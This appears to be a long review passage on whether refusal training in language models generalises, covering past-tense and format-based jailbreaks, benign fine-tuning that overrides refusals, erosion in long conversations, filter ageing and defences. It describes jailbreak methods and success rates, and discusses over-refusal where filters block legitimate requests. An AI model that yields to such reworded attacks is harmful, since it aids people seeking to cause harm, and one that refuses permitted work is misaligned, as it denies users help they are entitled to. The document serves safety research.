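Refusal training would be almost useless if it didn't carry over to new requests at all, because nobody can write a training example for every way of asking for something harmful. It does carry over to plain requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave eight models 100 undisguised requests covering ten kinds of harm, including fraud, hacking and harassment. Six of the models complied with at most one request. Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, complied with 6, and R2D2, a research model, complied with 23.

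Most of these requests were original to the benchmark, so the models had probably not trained on them word for word. But the ten kinds of harm came from OpenAI's usage policy, and developers had almost certainly covered them in training. The low rates therefore show that refusal training carries over to new requests about familiar kinds of harm. They are weaker evidence that it carries over to kinds of harm left out of training.

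Refusals also seem to carry over between languages. Dang and others (2024, cited by Andriushchenko and Flammarion) found that preference training in English affects a model's behaviour in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach found the same for training that reduces toxic text. Such training is related to refusal training, but a model can learn to avoid abusive language without learning to recognise a harmful request.

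A possible explanation is that models trained mainly on English represent a sentence in another language much as they represent its English translation. Refusals learned in English would then carry over to the other language. They should carry over less well to languages with little training text, and Wei and colleagues listed such languages among the gaps in safety training.

### The past-tense attack

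Andriushchenko and Flammarion then reworded the same 100 requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any rewording produced a harmful answer. They also tried the future tense, and later tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models. None of the models tested is current, but the study is a striking example of failed transfer because the change to each request was so small.

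| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
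| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |

GPT-4 judged the answers for the first three columns of results, and Llama-3 70B judged those for the last. Their ratings of harmfulness often differed, so the exact rates are uncertain. Both sets of ratings showed a large increase in harmful answers over plain requests for nearly every model.

The first rewording alone raised the success rate on GPT-4o to 57%, so repeated attempts account for just over a third of the increase. About 12 of the 100 requests failed all 20 times, whereas more than 98% would have succeeded within five attempts if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance. GPT-4o must therefore have refused some requests much more firmly than others. More attempts could still overcome much of this resistance, since every request in a separate set of 50 got a harmful answer within 100 attempts.

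The attack worked best on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, succeeding nearly every time on most models. It worked less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that these requests tend to contain words that reveal their harmful intent. If so, the models were relying partly on vocabulary, and changing the tense removed other surface features that they had learned to associate with harm.

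The difference between past and future tense fits this explanation too. Training data may contain more harmful requests about the future or about hypothetical events, or models may treat questions about the past as harmless history. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1-preview to reason about its safety policies before answering, but the attack still worked on them. When it succeeded, summaries of their reasoning often showed the models recognizing that a request might be harmful, then treating it as a question about history and answering it. Reasoning did not make the models refuse much more often, but it did reduce the harm in some answers. The models tended to give general information instead of detailed instructions, so their answers were often less useful to an attacker than the success rates suggest.

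### Adding the missing examples

Developers can close this gap once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They used the same 394 refusals in every training mix and varied only the number of ordinary conversations, from about 900 (30% refusals) to about 19,300 (2% refusals).

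| Share of refusals in the mix | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training carried over almost completely to new requests in the same style. With the 5% mix, the model refused all 50 test requests, none of which it had trained on. The 2% success rate for the 10% mix represents a single request. The 2% mix cut the attack's success rate by 50 percentage points while raising over-refusal by only three. Removing the remaining 24 points raised over-refusal by another 16.

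Training on more ordinary conversations seems to have helped the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With the 2% mix, it did better on both measures than Llama-3 8B, which complied with 27% of the past-tense requests and refused 19% of the harmless ones. But the researchers didn't report how often the retrained models refused harmless questions about the past, so a model that had simply become more likely to refuse any historical question could also have done well in this experiment.

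They also didn't test whether the new examples protected the model against other styles of attack. The experiment shows that a developer can repair a known weakness with a few hundred examples, but not that each repair makes the next unfamiliar attack less likely to succeed.

### When the format alone weakens a refusal

The past-tense attack changes the tense of a request. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied an even more ordinary feature, the format a user asks for. Many harmful requests in standard tests ask for a list, a guide or some other familiar kind of text. The researchers call these parts of a request "style patterns". They are not attack styles in themselves, because people use them all the time for harmless purposes.

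Xiao and colleagues took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and cut the style pattern from each, leaving only a phrase that named the harmful subject. They then tested both versions on 36 models from seven families. The original requests succeeded more often than the bare phrases against 32 of the models. On two of the benchmarks, this was true for 34 of the models.

The increase was largest in Mistral's models and small or negative in Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. Neither model size nor release date significantly predicted the increase, so newer and larger models were not reliably better at ignoring the format of a request.

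Some of the difference in this comparison could come from deleting the request itself. A bare phrase may not ask the model to do anything, and a model can respond to it with a harmless definition. Xiao and colleagues report that the effect persisted in a separate controlled experiment where they added their own style patterns. Their fine-tuning experiment is also less open to this objection because it compares differently trained models on the same requests.

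For that experiment, the researchers trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions and answers. Some copies were trained on instructions that asked for lists, some on instructions that asked for poems, and others on the original instructions or versions with the style removed. The researchers filtered out answers with any safety-related content. Even so, models trained on lists became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for lists, and models trained on poems became much more likely to comply with harmful requests for poems. The problem got worse when more of the training data was in the matching format. Whether the format came at the beginning or end of the instruction made little difference.

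Xiao and colleagues conclude that models learn to associate a format with harmless requests when it appears often in ordinary training. Two other findings support this. Models that gave relatively more attention to the style pattern than to the harmful subject tended to show a larger increase (a rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 is a perfect match). In the OLMo models, the patterns that made attacks succeed appeared more often in the instruction data used for training. Both findings are correlations, but the fine-tuning experiment changed the training format directly and produced the predicted effect.

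Ordinary training can therefore open new gaps in refusals as well as leave old ones in place. The proposed remedy, SafeStyle, adds a small number of safety examples in the same formats as the ordinary data. It preserved refusals better than five other defences in tests on three models. Developers can use it because they know which formats are in their training data, but there is less reason to expect it to protect against a format that an attacker invents later.

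### Why fixed tests overstate robustness

A fixed test can include only known attacks. Developers may have trained a new model against those attacks or similar ones before it is tested.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with an older attack, which uses strings of text found by an automated search on a different model. As judged by Llama-3 70B, this attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o. By the same measure, the past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Testing only the older attack would therefore have made GPT-4o look nearly immune to jailbreaks, even though it was more vulnerable than its predecessor to the simpler past-tense attack.

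R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist that kind of automated search. It complied with 98% of the past-tense requests.

Tests made from attacks on older models also exaggerate progress. An older and a newer model might be equally robust, each failing against 10% of all possible attacks, but not the same 10%. If testers collect only attacks that beat the older model, the older model will fail against all of them, while the newer one will withstand about 90%.

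This problem affects the fixed tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. OpenAI's attacker models generated the prompts by trying to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and the company acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. To test how well Astra's training generalised, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had not generated any of the training data. Astra had high refusal rates in these tests, which covered violence, biology and cybersecurity.

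In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if OpenAI built this set in the same way as the fixed tests, part of the improvement comes from the choice of attacks. Testing against an unseen attacker is also a weaker test than testing against an unseen attack style, because two automated attackers can discover the same tricks independently.

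In OpenAI's harder multi-turn tests, the attacker reads Astra's answers and changes its approach during the conversation. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. If attempts were independent, a model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 100 in a row only about 37%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each answer may succeed more often than these figures imply, while a model that refuses certain requests every time will hold out longer.

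Astra also did better than earlier models in the multi-turn tests. OpenAI kept the attackers in these tests out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against. This is the company's best evidence that Astra's robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks, because the result is hard to explain by familiarity with the attackers or by a fixed list of prompts. But OpenAI developed these attackers itself, and outside attackers may try approaches it has not considered.

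The number of attempts has a similar effect on attacks that hide instructions in web pages or files. In OpenAI's tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, measured per query. The testing company Gray Swan used a different set of attacks and estimated that 8.5% would succeed against Astra within 15 attempts, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the model withstands and what filters stop

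Besides training models to refuse, developers restrict what some accounts can do, look for misuse afterwards, and run classifiers, which are separate systems that look for dangerous requests or answers and block them. All of this can protect the public, but only the model's own behaviour shows whether refusal training generalises.

Filters, like models, can fail against new styles of attack. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the o1 models, OpenAI's input filters blocked 78% of the plain harmful requests but only 27% of the past-tense versions. The low success rate for plain requests is also harder to interpret, because the models never had to refuse the requests that the filters blocked.

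OpenAI has since strengthened its filters for GPT-5.6 by adding classifiers that read the model's internal activations and using automated attacks to find jailbreaks that the existing filters missed. Such classifiers also need to be tested on unfamiliar styles of attack, because the probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on activations lost much of their accuracy on new jailbreak methods. However, those probes predicted whether an attack would succeed, not whether a request was harmful.

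SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a clear recent example of filters hiding a model's weakness. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it on 17 November. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade safety screening of DNA orders.

| Version tested | Requests refused |
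|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, biological filters off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, all biological safeguards removed | 0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, early version, biological filters off | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, updated version, biological filters off | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, all production safeguards on | 100% |

GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in the assessment when its filters were on, so anyone who tested only the finished product would have found nothing wrong. The early version almost never refused with the filters off, although its predecessor always had. In some cases, it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that a user could still apply that help to a harmful sequence.

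OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported the problem. The second result therefore shows that OpenAI fixed a known fault, but it is weak evidence that the model would refuse in untested situations. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals important even when the filters work, because an attacker may get past the filters and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted users.

The same distinction applies to Anthropic's models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes Claude Fable 5 as a model of the more powerful Mythos class, with safeguards that restrict its use in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity. When one of the main filters blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.

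In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current 5.2. But in the same assessment, its underlying model, Claude Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. In longer conversations, Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

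These results are compatible because the first concerns the most severe failures of a protected product, while the second concerns how the model handles a broader range of harmful requests. The safety instructions on Anthropic's website, which are supplied as text with each conversation, also improved the model's responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that such instructions mostly change how readily a model refuses and have little effect on how well it recognises harm.

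### The cost of a wider margin

A filter can also catch more attacks by blocking anything that looks slightly suspicious. Anthropic's explanation of Fable 5's safeguards describes a safety margin, a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block in case some are dangerous. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that the filters would block more legitimate requests. In signal detection terms, widening the margin lowers the filter's C without raising its d′.

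The margin affects a minority of users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions never switched to the other model. But when harmful requests are rare, most of the switches can still be false alarms. For example, if the filters switched 4% of sessions and only one session in 1,000 was harmful, at least 97% of the switched sessions would be harmless. Interconnects describes the main cybersecurity and biology filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating for users.

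An attack's success rate depends on what testers count as success, and people can disagree about that. Shortly after Fable 5's launch in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts alone, but SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

### Newer models are not always more resistant

Robustness can also decline from one version of a model to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's system card for the two models, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI found that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests to compensate. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly mitigated. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had achieved better results two months earlier.

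Recent Claude models have also improved unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Sonnet 5 is generally more resistant to misuse, but slightly more vulnerable when someone supplies the opening words of its answer, the weakness that Qi and colleagues studied in Llama 2. Claude Opus 5 has a better balance on ordinary tests, where Anthropic reports that it still responds harmlessly to most single harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

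OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Together, these improvements are better evidence of greater skill than a lower attack success rate alone. But the results come from difficult conversations, not from the adaptive jailbreak tests, so they don't show whether Astra keeps this advantage under attack.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses when they come from users the company considers high-risk. This should stop more attacks from those accounts, but it should also lead to more refusals for any legitimate researchers among them. The change to GPT-6.2's refusal boundaries may involve a similar trade-off. Testers would have to put harmless requests into the same disguises and count the refusals to tell whether the change restored the model's ability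 to recognise disguised harm.

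## Does refusal training wear off?

Refusal training does not fade with time, because a model's weights stay the same while it is in use. Refusals can still fail later if someone fine-tunes the model again, a user keeps pressing until it complies, or attackers invent new jailbreaks after its training. Fine-tuning can do the most damage in the shortest time, although that damage is also the easiest to repair.

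### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Companies often fine-tune a general model for a particular job, such as answering customers or writing database queries. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that this can weaken refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. They trained two models for one pass on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on harmful data raised the rate much more, from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after just ten examples.

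Newer models have the same weakness, but its size depends on the fine-tuning method. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which leaves them unchanged and trains a small add-on. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model complied with before and after training on Alpaca.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
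|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Full fine-tuning seems to have damaged Llama too much for a careful company to release it. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, when guessing would score 25%. The LoRA model trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying in practice, because it complied with 45% of harmful requests but still scored 65% on the knowledge test, so its owner might not notice anything wrong.

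More refusal training beforehand gave little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on about 10,000 additional refusals, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised it to 60%. Choosing harmless examples that conflicted as little as possible with the model's safety training was not enough either. With the better of two selection methods, the original Llama model still complied with 53% of harmful requests, compared with 76% after training on random examples. The format of the data also matters, as the earlier experiments with lists and poems showed.

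### Lost or overridden?

Fine-tuning seems to override refusals more than it erases them. Guo and colleagues measured how strongly each layer of the Llama model favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in audio models, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left the detection of harm intact.

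Two other experiments by Guo and colleagues are weaker evidence. When they started the model's answer with an apology, compliance fell from 60% to 2%. But an apology had nearly the same effect on the version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so the drop doesn't show that anything from refusal training survived. They also copied activations from the original model's final layer into the fine-tuned model's, which restored 97% of its preference for refusing. The final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, so this result was close to guaranteed.

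### Repair and prevention

A little training brings refusals back, as we would expect if they were only overridden. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on ten safety examples reduced compliance to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found the same in a commercial model. Training GPT-4.1 to write database queries raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 12.4%, and ten safety examples returned it to 0%. They repaired smaller open models with a single safety example, which an algorithm chose from 256 candidates, in one or two minutes of computing time. Training on dialogue summaries raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from 1.5% to 30.9%, and the repair lowered it to 0%. Mistral 7B's compliance rose from 23.6% to 45.2%, then fell to 18.5% after the repair.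 The repair hardly affected how well the models did the new task.

The repair brought Mistral back to slightly below its original rate but did not make it safe. The tests also used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repaired models resisted jailbreaks as well as before. Extra refusal training can make models refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, but Zhang and colleagues did not count these refusals.

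Providers that fine-tune models for customers can also try to prevent the damage. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) propose making the model temporarily unsafe. During the customer's fine-tuning, the provider attaches an add-on that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The customer's training can then do little to make the model more compliant, so it mainly changes performance on the intended task. After training, the provider removes the add-on and merges in another that strengthens refusals.

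After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless maths problems, an undefended Llama 3 8B model gave harmful answers to 33.0% of test requests, compared with 8.7% for the defended one. When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, the rates were 75.2% for the undefended model and 8.1% for the defended one. The defended models were also better at maths. Preparing the add-ons took 30 minutes of computing time, but the provider could reuse them for every customer. Merging them took about 15 seconds each time.

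Mixing safety examples into the customer's data worked just as well when that data was harmless (7.9%), but not when 10% of it was harmful (19.6%). The more elaborate defence is therefore useful mainly against customers who might be trying to remove the model's refusals. Mixing helped less in 2023, when it lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to about 20%. Ham and colleagues tested only models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well their method would work on the much larger models that companies sell.

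### Long conversations

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledging in August 2025 that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The training doesn't change during a conversation, but the text the model responds to grows to include the user's earlier arguments and the model's own replies.

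*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured how three open models responded to a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply, and the table shows the share it judged safe.

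| Model and request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies can fall even if the model's resistance stays constant. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of giving in at each reply and, once it gives in, keeps complying. Only 53% of conversations would still be safe at the sixth reply, which is about what Salmani and Lewis found. This can't be the whole explanation, because fewer than 1% would still be safe at the 51st reply. The models must have returned to safe replies in some conversations or resisted much more firmly in others.

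The user's messages also became less openly harmful over time, according to the classifier, while the model's replies became more harmful. That suggests the earlier conversation influenced the replies, although a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused the decline, and their two starting requests are too few to show how common such declines are.

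The classifier may have made mistakes in long conversations too. *LongGuard* (2026) tested models that detect unsafe content and found that the share of it they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the text grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Their accuracy on safe content fell by only about one point. Most of the loss came from harmless text diluting the harmful text. Detection fell from 76% to 25% when the added text was harmless, but only from about 85% to 67% when it repeated the harmful text. A classifier with this weakness would underestimate how unsafe the late replies were. However, a classifier that read the whole conversation might also call a harmless reply unsafe because of what came before it.

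### Length without persuasion

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of context length without a persistent user by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks for AI agents. With random text placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, or by half according to the main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

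Length therefore has no consistent effect on refusals, and some of the changes may have little to do with safety. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks fell by half, so it may have refused partly because it could no longer follow instructions. Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so its extra compliance would not have helped an attacker much.

Longer conversations can also make models refuse harmless requests more often. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested 30 scenarios, each with 20 harmless prompts in a row, and found that DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% to an average of 56% across the 20 turns. Compliance in the last few turns was probably lower still. If the same model complied with more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones as a conversation went on, its d′ would fall. These studies used different models and tests, so they don't show that this happens.

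### Does a firm refusal last?

Some refusals withstand repeated persuasion. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), one model spent five turns trying to persuade another to write essays against an established scientific or historical consensus. Across 540 conversations, most successes came by the third turn. On Holocaust denial, the success rate stayed at or near zero. The paper concludes that ten or more turns probably wouldn't change this, but it tested only five, and the models Salmani and Lewis tested kept getting worse well past the fifth turn.

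*Useless but Safe* (2026) found that conversations that began with a firm refusal ended with harmfulness scores similar to those of conversations that didn't. The two results are compatible if a single refusal is a weak predictor of how a model will respond to further pressure, and consistent refusals across many conversations on a topic are a better one.

Developers can improve behaviour in long conversations by training for them. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates that improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often responses are still unsafe.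 The tests covered people in distress and signs of violent intent rather than determined attempts at jailbreaking.

### When the attacks change

A defence can also become less effective without changing. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month's prompts and tested it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

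Regular retraining prevented most of this decline. Each week, the researchers retrained the detector on its own labels for the new prompts. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 95.8% for the detector they didn't retrain. Labelling every prompt by hand would have worked no better. In the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly.

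This works only if attacks change gradually, because the detector must recognise most new jailbreaks before it can learn from them. It caught 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from the data. A second system, which checked whether a suspicious prompt could also get answers to other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

The real rate of ageing could be faster or slower, because Piet and colleagues estimated the popularity of many jailbreaks from votes on a website and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade this particular detector. They also studied a detector, not a model's own refusals. Developers retrain large models less often than they retrain detectors, and the researchers say that safety training can lag months or more behind the latest jailbreaks.

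A defender may need only one example of a new attack to respond to it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on six attack styles. They had a language model write 1,000 variations on the examples from each style, then fine-tuned a filter on those variations. With one example per style, the success rate of attacks in the same style fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the filter had trained on other codes. The share of harmless requests that the filter blocked rose only slightly.

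These altered versions are a weaker test than a new style would be, and the researchers wrote them without trying to beat the updated filter. The method also depends on someone noticing a successful attack. That may be acceptable when each attack does limited harm, but not when a single one could be catastrophic.

### What a reminder does

A reminder for employees has to restore both knowledge and attention. In the German study, reminders left people better at detecting phishing than they were before the tutorial, but not as good as they were at their peak. Methods for restoring a model's refusals have different effects and costs.

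| What weakened the defence | What restores it | How often | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees forget or stop paying attention | A short text, video or exercise, with partial effect | About every six months, on limited evidence | Every employee's time |
| Someone fine-tunes the model | One to 50 safety examples, which restore refusals of plain requests | After each round of fine-tuning | Minutes of computing for a small model |
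| A conversation runs long | A new conversation, or training on long ones | Whenever the conversation becomes risky | Lost context, or more training |
| Attackers change their methods | Retraining on recent attacks | Weekly or monthly, and after any very new attack | Finding the attack and retraining the filter |

An eight-minute reminder for all 2,200 people at the German office would take about 290 working hours each time. A developer can update one filter and protect every user of the system at once. But a company that fine-tunes its own copy of a model has to check and repair that copy itself.

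"Decay" is a misleading word for these losses, because they don't simply grow with time, and periodic refreshers may not fix them. Fine-tuning can do most of its damage within 100 examples, and a scheduled refresher won't help if someone fine-tunes the model again the next day. Starting a new conversation removes the effects of a long one, but the model also loses any warning signs about the user. OpenAI now has ChatGPT keep short safety summaries for a limited time in rare, high-risk cases, which improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

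"Wear off" is most misleading when it describes a defence that attackers have learned to get around. An unchanged filter will still catch the attacks it caught on its first day, whereas an employee who forgets a lesson may fall for the same trick again. Developers can find damage from fine-tuning by repeating their original safety tests, but those tests won't show that a filter is outdated, because it will keep passing them.

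## Can models be trained to resist attacks they have never seen?

Training can make models more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, sometimes without any examples of jailbreaks. In a 2026 experiment, five open models rejected an average of 96% of attacks after training on just 15 plain harmful requests. Against two attacks that could adapt to the trained models, the average was 85%.

Developers who retrain a model after each new jailbreak can respond only to attacks that someone has already found. To prepare models for unseen attacks, researchers have tried training them on combinations of known tricks, teaching them to reason about safety rules, and interfering with their internal activity during training. A newer method adjusts only a few of a model's components. Any of these methods could lower attack success by making the model refuse more often, so each also needs to be tested on harmless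 requests.

### Are new jailbreaks made from old parts?

Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, argue that new jailbreaks are mostly new combinations of old tricks, which they call adversarial skills. One such skill, presenting a harmful request as academic research, appears in attacks that otherwise look different. If this is right, a developer could prepare a model for future attacks without foreseeing each one.

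To test this, Dabas and colleagues collected attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated system identified 16,901 skills, many of them near-duplicates, that the attacks used to turn plain harmful requests into jailbreaks. The researchers then compressed the skills from attacks before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, and language models wrote a readable description of each.

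The method, dictionary learning, represents each skill as a list of numbers and approximates a new skill s as a weighted sum of the dictionary's entries d:

s ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇

Most of the weights w are zero, so only a few entries contribute. The researchers used an average of five to seven entries to reconstruct skills found in attacks published after the cutoff. The reconstructions improved as the researchers added more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off. They take this as a sign that truly new tricks are becoming rare.

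However, explaining an attack afterwards is much easier than predicting it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five entries from 397, and the reconstruction identifies the right five only once the attack is known.

The test also covers only about three months of later attacks, and researchers who publish within months of each other often build on the same ideas. Attackers who want their methods to keep working have less reason to publish them. Broad dictionary entries could make the fit look better than it is, since an entry like "present the request as research" describes many texts. Reconstructing ordinary persuasive writing with the same dictionary would help check this. If that worked equally well, the fit would be little evidence that the dictionary captures anything specific to jailbreaks.

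### Practising with combinations

Training tests the idea better, because practice can help a model even when nobody knows which attack will come next. Dabas and colleagues combined skills from the dictionary to disguise harmful requests, then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B to resist them. Both models gave less harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and over-refusal stayed low.

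The project's website reports that one of the trained models resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Fewer harmful answers at a similar rate of over-refusal mean a higher d′, so the trained model was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more suspicious. The comparison doesn't show how much of that skill came from the training, because the two models differ in many other ways.

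The researchers also found that covering more skills helped more than adding training examples. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that refusal training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks, even with thousands of examples. To resist more elaborate attacks, the models needed practice with deeper combinations of tricks, because resisting each one separately was not enough.

So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. Training a model on many combinations of old tricks prepares it for some later attacks, which is useful even if nobody can predict them. It gives less protection against a trick that isn't in the dictionary, and such a trick can be as simple as putting a request in the past tense.

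### Teaching the rules instead of the answers

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o1 and o3 to reason about the company's written safety policy before answering. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company started with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data, and the judge that scored the model's answers during reinforcement learning had access to the policy.

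Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers to reward. The model never saw them and had to infer them from examples. A model that knows the rules might apply them to cases the examples didn't cover, much as the German students who understood web addresses could still spot fake ones months later. Pausing to reason also resembles mindfulness training for employees.

In an example from OpenAI, a user wrote a request in a simple letter code and told o1 not to reveal the decoded message. In its reasoning, the model decoded the request, identified the attempt to trick it and checked the policy, and it then refused. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could read encoded requests but often failed to refuse them, a kind of failure that reasoning should prevent.

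In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so d′ rose. But o1 was also a more capable model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to unfamiliar situations, but gives no figures in that account. The past-tense attack still worked on most requests to o1-preview.

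### What small models learn from reasoning

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied the method to six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Reasoning models of various sizes (the "teachers") wrote the examples used to train the six models (the "students"). The researchers then tested the students on three sets of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the training data.

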